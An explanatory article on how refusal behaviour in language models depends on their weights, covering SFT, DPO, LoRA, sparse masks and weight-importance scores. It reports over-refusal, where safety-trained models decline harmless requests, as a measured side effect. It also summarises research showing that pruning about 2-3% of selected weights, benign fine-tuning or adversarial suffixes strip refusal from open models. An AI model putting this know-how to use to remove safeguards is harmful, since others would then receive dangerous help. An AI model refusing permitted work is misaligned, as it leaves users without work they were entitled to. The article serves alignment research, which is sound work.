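# Sparse parameter masks for safety fine-tuning: how much of a model must change to alter refusal behaviour

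## Refusal training, model weights and parameter masks

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training. For most chat models, part of that training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Researchers have looked for the weights on which refusal depends, and several groups report that these make up only a few per cent of the model. Such reports can be tested with a parameter mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight, where a 1 marks the weight as selected.

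How much of a model must change to alter refusal matters to developers who align models (train them to behave as intended). They would like to add or adjust refusal by changing few weights, because every change risks harming other abilities. It also matters to companies that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), because this training can unintentionally weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this effect in seven chat models using Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all 21 Alpaca runs, by a median of 22 percentage points. If refusal rested on a few known weights, a fine-tuning service could keep them fixed during training.

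### The matrices in a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream as it passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by matrices as the first step in computing a result, then adds that result back to the vector. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

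Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query and key matrices each produce a short vector for every token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. The value matrix determines what content moves between them, and the output matrix converts that content into a vector that the layer can add to the stream. The MLP processes each token separately. In Llama-type models, its gate and up matrices each produce a longer vector from the token's vector. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate's result, multiplies it entry by entry with the up matrix's result, and uses a down matrix to shrink the product to the width of the stream. Each layer therefore has seven matrices, and Llama-3.1-8B has 224 in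 total. One query matrix alone holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A row or column of such a matrix is called a neuron, and some masks select neurons instead of single weights.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this routinely. A model may therefore fail to refuse even if a refusal mechanism in its middle layers is intact.

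### How training produces refusal

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts and the answers they want, which for harmful prompts are refusals. The training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the loss on that word is 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

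Refusal data can be a small part of a model's fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data list of Olmo 3, an open model whose supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage has about 2.1 million examples. Two of the safety collections on that list, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, supply 49,965 and 10,957 of those examples.

Training a model to imitate refusals can make it refuse too much. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 safety examples in Hausa. Another model, Gemini, classified 40.5% of its responses to harmless prompts as refusals, up from 9.6% before fine-tuning. A second stage of training reduced this to 11%, though the answers became much less fluent.

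That second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training item is a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a dispreferred answer y₋. The method compares the model under training, π, with a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, π_ref:

margin = β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ]

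loss = −log σ(margin)

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times more likely and the other ten times less likely, the margin rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the other, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have a larger effect on the update.

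For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer refuses and the dispreferred one complies. The roles swap for a harmless prompt, which is how DPO can reduce over-refusal. Pairs for harmful prompts can be scarce. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) obtained 58,272 pairs from a fine-tuned version of the open model Apertus, but only 5,088 came from harmful prompts. The model never complied with most harmful prompts, so there was no bad answer to contrast with the refusal.

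The DPO loss does not refer to harm, so the model learns whatever behaviour the preference pairs favour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found samples in Dolci, the open dataset behind Olmo 3's later training, that teach compliance with unsafe requests. Results on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and XSTest, got worse after DPO on that data.

### LoRA

Both kinds of training can update every weight, but many experiments, and many customers, use a method that trains far fewer parameters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced this method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W₀, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together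 hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W₀.

Hu and colleagues restricted the adaptation to two matrices per layer and cut the file for a customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A provider can therefore keep one base model and many small customer files. It can also merge a file into the weights so that the model runs no slower than before.

Unlike a sparse mask, with which it is easily confused, LoRA can change every weight in a matrix, because the product BA generally has a nonzero value in every position. Training 0.8% as many numbers as the matrix has weights can therefore alter all 16.8 million of them, while a mask that selects 0.8% of the weights leaves the other 99.2% unchanged.

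### What a mask can test

An importance score might select two weights, 0.9 and −0.4, from a matrix of nine. Researchers can then set the selected weights to zero, train only those weights, or freeze them and train the rest. In the example below, a training step adds 0.1 to every weight being trained.

```
weights            mask       switched off       only these trained   these frozen
 0.8  -0.2   0.1   0  0  0    0.8  -0.2   0.1     0.8  -0.2   0.1      0.9  -0.1   0.2
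 0.3   0.9  -0.5   0  1  0    0.3   0.0  -0.5     0.3   1.0  -0.5      0.4   0.9  -0.4
-0.4   0.6   0.2   1  0  0    0.0   0.6   0.2    -0.3   0.6   0.2     -0.4   0.7   0.3
```

Here W denotes the weights, M the mask, G the gradient, η the step size and ⊙ entry-by-entry multiplication. Switching off the selected weights gives W ⊙ (1 − M). Masked fine-tuning trains only the selected weights, replacing W with W − η M ⊙ G at each step. Freezing the selected weights replaces W with W − η (1 − M) ⊙ G at each step.

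These operations test different claims. Let the input be (1, 1, 1), so that each output is the sum of a row, and suppose the model refuses whenever the second output is above zero. That output starts at 0.7. Turning the selected weights off lowers it to −0.2 and stops the refusal, so refusal in the current model depends on the weight 0.9. Training that weight alone could move the output to any value, so it is also enough to change the behaviour. But training the neighbouring weight, 0.3, would work equally well, so success with one mask does not show that the mask is special. A masked fine-tuning experiment therefore needs a control that trains the same number of randomly chosen weights.

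If the 0.9 weight is frozen, the other weights can still train. If training changes the 0.3 weight to −0.6, the second output is again −0.2, the same value that deleting the 0.9 weight produced. Freezing that weight therefore does not prevent the behaviour from changing.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed fewer than 3% of the weights from Llama-2 chat models. The attack success rate, scored by the absence of refusal phrases, rose from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. So the models needed those weights to refuse. But when Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate still reached 89%,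 compared with 94% when nothing was frozen.

Freezing worked better for Li and Kim (2026) in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. After the same 7B model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, GPT-4 graded 16.1% of the model's responses to harmful prompts as highly harmful. That share fell to 7.2% when they froze the units they had labelled safety-critical and the top 6% of those that serve both safety and utility. Li and Kim froze whole neurons and channels, while Wei's group froze individual weights. The two studies also used different prompts and scorers, so their results do not directly contradict each other. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports reshaping refusal with masked fine-tuning that edits at most 5% of a model's weights.

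A mask can also apply to quantities other than the weights themselves. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. A mask of all zeros gives the base model, all ones gives the fine-tuned model, and anything in between keeps part of the change. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) rewrites each matrix in new coordinates, chosen with safety data, and then freezes selected coefficients. A small set of these coefficients can correspond to many ordinary weights, so percentages from the two kinds of mask are not comparable.

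### Four outcomes to measure

An experiment with any of these masks should report how often the model refuses harmful prompts, how often its responses contain unsafe content, how often it refuses harmless prompts, and how well it does ordinary tasks, because omitting any of these measures can make a bad result look good.

Testing refusals only on harmful prompts can hide over-refusal. In the safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), one comparison model correctly refused 99.6% of harmful prompts but handled only 5.7% of benign prompts correctly. It would look like the safest model in the table if only the harmful prompts were counted.

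Utility matters because a model that can't write coherently can still score as safe. Before any fine-tuning, the Qwen model in the Hausa experiment had a perfect refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts. Lemofouet and colleagues found that 96.2% of those responses were of low linguistic quality and that the model often failed to engage with the prompt. It could hardly write Hausa. Fine-tuning can also make a model incoherent, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent responses for which the safety verdict is unreliable.

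One minus the unsafe rate only approximates the refusal rate. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two of their scorers on 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. One counts a response as a refusal if it is coherent and has an explicit refusal phrase in its first 400 characters. The other, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labels responses safe or unsafe. The refusal decision and the safety label disagreed on 9,653 responses, or about 11%. Of these, 8,917 matched no refusal phrase but were rated safe, and the other 736 were counted as refusals but rated unsafe.

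In a typical response from the large group, the model was asked for a program that steals company data. It repeated the request and said that doing this is illegal and unethical, but neither declined nor helped the attacker. The share of such responses varies between experiments, which makes scoring by refusal phrases worse than a shortcut with a constant error of 11%. After harmful fine-tuning, they made up 7% of responses with no layers frozen and 30% with a block of layers frozen. Freezing the layers appeared almost completely ineffective when responses were scored by refusal phrases, but somewhat effective when they were scored by Llama-Guard.

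Some developers now want safe answers that are not refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a refusal with alternatives, and a partial answer that stays general where detail would be dangerous. The reinforcement learning reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe answer receives no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal receives little. A model trained this way may refuse less often than its predecessor and still produce less unsafe content.

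The scorers also make errors. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with the model's style, and uses a language model as judge instead. Guard models can treat a refusal phrase as a shortcut to their verdict, a problem that *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tries to fix. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which scorer produced it. Wei's group counted replies without refusal phrases as successful attacks, so their rate would have included the reply about stealing company data.

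## Ways to measure how much of a model has changed

The claim that safety training changes only a small part of a model can mean that it trains few parameters, leaves most weights unchanged, makes a low-rank change, or moves the weights a short distance. For the same training run, these four measures can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### One matrix, four measures

A rank-1 LoRA for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such as a query matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, consists of one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each. Its 8,192 trained values equal only 0.05% of the matrix's 16.8 million weights in number, but like any LoRA, it can still change all of those weights.

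The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix's output. A rank-1 change can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. A mask that selects 1% of the weights trains about 168,000 values, 20 times as many as the rank-1 LoRA, and its change can have a rank of up to 4,096. Training only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal can also produce a full-rank change, because each weight affects a different component of the output.

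| Change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Values trained | Weights that can change | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA | 8,192 | 16.8 million (100%) | 1 |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 131,072 | 16.8 million (100%) | 16 |
| Diagonal only | 4,096 | 4,096 (0.02%) | 4,096 |
| 1% mask | 168,000 | 168,000 (1%) | 4,096 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million | 16.8 million (100%) | 4,096 |

Researchers often measure how far the weights moved with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. If a rank-1 update moves each of the 16.8 million weights by 0.001, its norm is 4.1. A 1% mask gives the same norm if each selected weight moves by 0.01. The spectral norm is the largest change in output that ΔW can cause for an input of length 1. It is also 4.1 for the rank-1 update, but only about 0.13 for the masked one if the positions and signs are random, because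 the effect spreads over many directions. The stable rank is the square of the Frobenius norm divided by the square of the spectral norm, which is 1 for the rank-1 update and about 1,000 for the masked one. Weak directions add little to the stable rank, whereas ordinary rank counts every direction equally.

Norms are useful for checking where training changed the weights, for instance whether freezing some made the others move further, but they are poor guides to how behaviour changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained small networks on images of digits and measured how much of an earlier task the networks forgot. The spectral norm of the weight change explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, and the sum of the absolute changes explained 34%. The KL divergence, which measures how far the network's output probabilities on the new task have moved from the original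 ones, explained 96%. In language models, it explained 71%. These results are a reason to measure behaviour directly rather than infer it from distances between weights, although forgetting a task is not the same as losing refusal.

### The base of a percentage

The percentage of weights changed also depends on which weights are counted in the total. Some methods for adding refusals edit only columns of the MLP down matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 down matrices has 14,336 columns of 4,096 weights, and together they hold 1.88 billion of the model's 8.03 billion weights. Editing 20% of these columns changes about 376 million weights, which is 6.7% of the MLP weights and 4.7% of the model.

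It also matters whether a percentage counts the weights that training was allowed to change or those that did change. Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but many can end up with their original values.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the published weights of ten models from before and after this stage, and counted DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning. They report that training altered roughly 5–30% of the weights, with exact figures ranging from 4.0% for a version of Eurus to 31.5% for DeepSeekMath. DPO altered 18.6% of the weights of Tulu 3 8B. Supervised fine-tuning altered 85–94%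 of weights.

Nearly every matrix had a similar share of altered weights, but the small normalisation weights between blocks hardly changed. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues give ranks, the average update had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank. The changes from reinforcement learning were therefore sparse but high-rank, like the 1% mask above, so a low-rank LoRA could not have reproduced them exactly.

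These counts treat a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Making that threshold a thousand times smaller raises the share of weights counted as changed from 19% to 48% for a model trained with PPO and from 4% to 28% for Eurus, but barely affects it for DeepSeekMath.

Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each altered 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights altered in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59.1% of the weights altered in one run and 33.2% of those altered in the other, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance. Training evidently favours some weights over others. But even in the two nearly identical runs, about 40% of the weights altered in each were unchanged in the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training must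 use a single fixed set.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the altered weights was enough to match full training. They took the mask of altered weights from a finished run, returned to the starting model, and repeated the training on those weights alone. For DPO, the average score on five reasoning tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 after full training. For PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that rewards steps of reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics test was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. When the final models from the repeated and original runs were compared, 94.0% of weights agreed to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all agreed to within 0.0001.

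The scores are good evidence that the mask was sufficient, but the complete agreement to within 0.0001 is weaker than it looks, because many weights probably never moved that far in either run. The learning rate was 0.0000005, so a weight that moves by about that much per step needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001. The mask was also available only after a full run, and the comparison was with full training, not with a random mask of the same size.

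The number of weights that changed depended more on the training data than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, filtered for correctness, left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left fewer than 8% unchanged. Adding or removing a penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% against 68.8% unchanged). If the same holds for safety data, training on refusals written by people or by another model should change most of the weights, while training on refusals sampled from the model itself should change far fewer.

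### Rounding or the algorithm?

Other researchers suspected that much of this sparsity came from how computers store the weights. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, and any update too small to round to the next value leaves the stored weight unchanged.

According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), an update must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bfloat16 value. A weight of 0.01 must move by about 0.00004, but a typical step in their reinforcement learning runs was 0.000003, less than a tenth of that. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterward. Small updates can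 still take effect later, because standard training software accumulates them in a 32-bit master copy of the weights until the bfloat16 value changes. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to such a master copy can change every weight, while updates made directly in bfloat16 need a larger learning rate to make up for rounding.

In the most direct test of whether number format affects sparsity, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the same training in a 32-bit format. The models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. This implies that the finding that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged is partly due to the number format used.

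Rounding also makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged under a threshold of 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted with a test that detects any change in the stored value. Across their set of models, which included newer ones, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning changed between 81% and 99%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but these results contradict the claim that it always leaves at least 70% of them unchanged.

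Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because the software keeps its running totals in 32 bits and the visible changes fall in consistent places. Five runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, altered overlapping sets of weights. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights altered by either of two runs were altered by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The altered weights formed stripes along rows or columns. The researchers attribute this pattern to reinforcement learning taking small steps that avoid the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly. The model learned worst when they trained only the weights most aligned with those directions. When they trained small weights outside that group, the results closely tracked full training.

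Rounding could explain some of the overlap, since smaller updates are enough to change small weights and every run starts with the same small weights. The learning rate also complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lower rate to stay stable, and when Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the sparsity disappeared.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can change the count even more. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with two optimizers. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which enlarges small updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not rescale updates this way. By the 2025 work's threshold of 0.00001, AdamW altered about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, a difference of several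 hundred times. Their average scores on six benchmarks were still nearly equal, at 55.6 and 55.8.

An explanation that does not depend on number formats comes from Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. For each weight i they compute the diagonal Fisher value Fᵢ: the average squared effect that a small change in the weight has on the log-probability of the model's own responses. They prove that the weight's expected gradient gᵢ obeys

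|gᵢ| ≤ s × √Fᵢ

where s depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, s is the spread of the rewards. In supervised fine-tuning it measures how much the training answers differ from what the model would have written, and it can be very large. A weight with a low Fisher value therefore receives small expected updates as long as s stays moderate, which fits the sparse results for training on a model's own answers.

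Zhang and colleagues then ran the control that was missing from the 2025 experiment. They chose the weights with the highest Fisher values before training, froze the rest, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. Training 0.1% of the weights recovered 85% of the gain from full training, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random masks of the same size did substantially worse. A small, well-chosen set of weights can therefore be enough for learning mathematics, though Zhang and colleagues note that such a set need not be unique.

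The two accounts are compatible. The data and the algorithm make most updates very small, and 16-bit storage rounds many of them to zero. These small updates seem to matter little, since the 32-bit models kept them and performed no better. But a figure such as "20% of weights changed" also depends on the number format, the threshold, the learning rate and the optimizer. Most of these experiments trained models on mathematics or code, and none of their percentages is an estimate for refusal.

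### Low-rank safety training

For refusal, the evidence about rank is more direct than the evidence about natural sparsity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on a single direction in the activations, the vectors that pass through the model as it runs. This suggests that a very low-rank change might be enough to teach refusal.

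Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, fine-tuned three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. They updated either all the weights or only a rank-1 LoRA on the MLP matrices. Safety training often makes reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer, worse at reasoning. The researchers scored responses to 310 harmful prompts with Llama-Guard-3-8B and tested the models on mathematics, science and code.

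Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but reduced their reasoning accuracy. The rank-1 LoRA reached similar safety and kept accuracy close to that of the original model, with slight drops in some tests and gains in others. Of the ranks tried on the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off on one benchmark and nearly the best on another. In most layers of that model, the weight change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, so most of the directions in which full fine-tuning moved the weights were unnecessary for refusing these prompts.

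In mathematics and science, a rank-1 LoRA on only the up matrices of 16 middle layers, out of 48, matched one on the up matrices of all layers. It did slightly worse in code. Adapters on early or late layers did noticeably worse. Each up matrix in this model is 13,824 × 5,120, so the 16 adapters train about 303,000 values, or 0.002% of the size of the model. They can still alter all 1.13 billion weights in those matrices, nearly 8% of the model. The experiment is strong evidence that refusal training needs few trained values and few directions, but it doesn't show whether changing only a few weights would be enough.

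Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, and their reasoning benchmarks did not measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

They explain the result with a simplified linear model, in which a matrix already fits one task and then learns another. If the new task needs rank r₀ and the LoRA has a larger rank r, the loss on the old task is at most about

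C × (r − r₀) / d

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero and d is the stable rank of the old task. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the LoRA has rank 8. If the old ability has a stable rank of 118.5, one of the values in their simulations, the bound is 6% of C. At 15.5 it is 45%. Extra rank should therefore do little harm to a complex ability such as reasoning and more harm to a simple one. The derivation assumes that the two tasks depend on separate input directions, which already removes much of the possible interference.

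As a check, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special reasoning training, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and utility. They take this as support for the theory because they consider following instructions simpler than reasoning.

Results from larger models of the same general kind suggest the opposite. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained three ordinary instruction-tuned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, and LoRA preserved their abilities well. The table gives the percentage of WildJailbreak jailbreaks that succeeded and the scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH-500.

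| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
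| LoRA | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

Part of the collapse after full fine-tuning is probably over-refusal. Mou and colleagues read the responses and found that the fully fine-tuned models often declined harmless requests. LoRA stopped fewer jailbreaks than full fine-tuning, but a further comparison suggests that, for Qwen, it did not preserve ability simply by training the model less. Full fine-tuning of Qwen on a mixture of safety and general data left 16.25% of jailbreaks successful and a MATH-500 score of 61.4, both worse than with LoRA. For Llama, full fine-tuning on the mixture did better than LoRA on MMLU (63.41) but worse on jailbreaks and mathematics.

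Mou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which is that the LoRA update lies largely at right angles to the main directions of the original matrices and so interferes little with what they already do. Xue and Mirzasoleiman make a similar assumption in their theory, but the two groups disagree about whether the benefit extends beyond reasoning models. They used different model sizes and different tests of utility, either of which could explain the disagreement. Running both sets of tests on instruction-tuned models of several sizes would help settle it.

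Rank 1 is also lower than the ranks commonly used. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses rank 8 for safety training of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses rank 32 on the query and value matrices of reasoning models. If Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result holds for other models and data, these ranks allow weights to change in many more directions than refusal requires.

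## Scoring weights for their importance to refusal

A rank-1 LoRA can teach refusal with very few trained values, but it changes every weight in the matrices it adapts, so it doesn't show which weights refusal depends on. To build a mask, researchers need to score each weight by its importance to refusal. Deleting the weights one at a time and checking whether the model still refuses would take 8 billion rounds of testing for a model with 8 billion weights, so researchers estimate the scores for all the weights at once.

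### SNIP and Wanda

Two widely used scores, SNIP and Wanda, come from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting its least important weights. Wei and colleagues used them to find the weights most important to refusal. They gave harmful prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat, recorded its refusals, and computed the scores from 128 prompt-refusal pairs.

SNIP starts from L, the model's loss on a recorded refusal. For a weight W,

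SNIP score = average over the examples of | W × ∂L/∂W |

Deleting a weight W changes it by −W, so multiplying W by the gradient ∂L/∂W estimates the size of the resulting change in the loss L. For a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2, the estimate is 0.1. It assumes the loss changes linearly as the weight goes to zero and the other weights stay fixed, so it becomes less reliable when many weights are deleted at once.

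SNIP takes the absolute value before it averages. If a weight has magnitude 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2 on one refusal and −0.2 on another, the signed effects cancel, but the weight still scores 0.1. This matters because the refusals here were the model's own, and signed gradients average out to zero over many responses sampled from a model's own probabilities. The drawback is that a high score doesn't show whether deleting the weight would make these refusals more or less likely.

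Wanda needs no gradient:

Wanda score = |W| × ‖X‖

X lists the weight's input at each token of the response, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of those inputs. Suppose the weight is −0.2 and its input is 3 on one token and 4 on the next. Then ‖X‖ is 5 and the score is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Deleting the weight would change one component of the layer's output by 0.6 on the first token and 0.8 on the second. The norm of those two changes is also 1.0, so the score exactly measures how much deleting a single weight changes the layer's output.

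The score is exact only for that layer's output, and later layers may cancel the change or be unaffected by it. The refusals affect the score only through X, which is the same for every weight in a column of the matrix. A large weight whose input is usually large will therefore score high on almost any text, whether or not the weight is involved in refusing.

### Set difference

SNIP has a milder form of the same problem. A model must understand a request before it can refuse it, so many of the weights that matter for refusing also matter for other tasks. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, 91–95% of the neurons most active on benign tasks were also among the most active on safety-critical ones.

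Wei's group dealt with this by computing every score twice, once on refusals and once on ordinary answers from Alpaca, from which they had filtered anything related to safety. They took the top share of each list and kept the weights that were on the safety list but not on the utility list. They call this set difference. In a row of five weights, with the top 40% taken from each list, it works like this:

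```
weight               1      2      3      4      5
safety score        0.90   0.70   0.10   0.05   0.40
utility score       0.95   0.10   0.60   0.05   0.20

top 40%, safety      x      x
top 40%, utility     x             x
selected                    x
```

The first weight has the highest safety score, but the method excludes it because it also has the highest utility score. Only the second weight remains. The fifth weight's safety score is twice its utility score, but it is not on the safety list because the method uses the scores' ranks, not the ratio between them.

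Refusal therefore also depends on weights that the method does not select. In this example, the model may need the first weight to refuse, but the method excludes it because the model may also need it for everything else. In Llama-2-7B-chat, when the two lists were equally long, 37–54% of the top safety weights were also on the utility list.

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to think the discarded part matters. The researchers located neurons by contrasting activations while models generated text, and restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of the neurons. The key neurons for safety overlapped heavily with those for helpfulness, but the two behaviours needed different activation patterns in the shared neurons. If the same holds for weights, set difference leaves out a part of the refusal mechanism that other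 abilities share.

Wei and colleagues also looked for directions instead of single weights. For each matrix they collected the outputs it produced during refusals and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which those outputs vary most. They did the same for ordinary answers. The part of the matrix specific to refusal is then

ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

where Π_s keeps only the main output directions for refusals and I − Π_u removes the main directions for ordinary answers. This plays the same role as set difference, with directions (which the researchers call ranks) in place of weights.

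### Deleting the selected weights from Llama-2

The best-known result in this field is the loss of refusal when Wei and colleagues removed the weights or directions they had selected. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. An attack again counts as successful if the response contains no refusal phrases, and accuracy is averaged over the same six multiple-choice tasks.

| Removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
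|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.86% of weights, utility weights spared | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 2.10% of weights, utility weights spared | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 2.41% of weights, utility weights spared | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| At most 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix, utility directions spared | 0.65–0.71 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Highest-scoring safety weights, utility weights not spared | complete loss of safety | about 0.35 |

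Wei and colleagues summarise these results by saying that safety-critical regions make up about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the ranks, and they describe the effect on utility as mild. But three of the six tasks have two possible answers and the other three usually have four, so random guessing would score about 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore removes about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Removing directions reduced accuracy much less but also left more refusals in place.

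The last row shows why set difference matters. An accuracy of 0.35 is no better than guessing, so the model probably can't write a grammatical refusal, and a scorer that looks for refusal phrases will count its output as a successful attack. The loss of safety in that row is therefore not evidence that the deleted weights were specifically connected to refusal.

The number of weights that seem necessary for refusal also depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. In Llama-2-13B-chat, removing less than 1% of the weights raised the attack success rate on plain harmful prompts to only 13–30%. When the prompts included an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals, the rate was 82–92%. The same suffixes never succeeded against the intact model.

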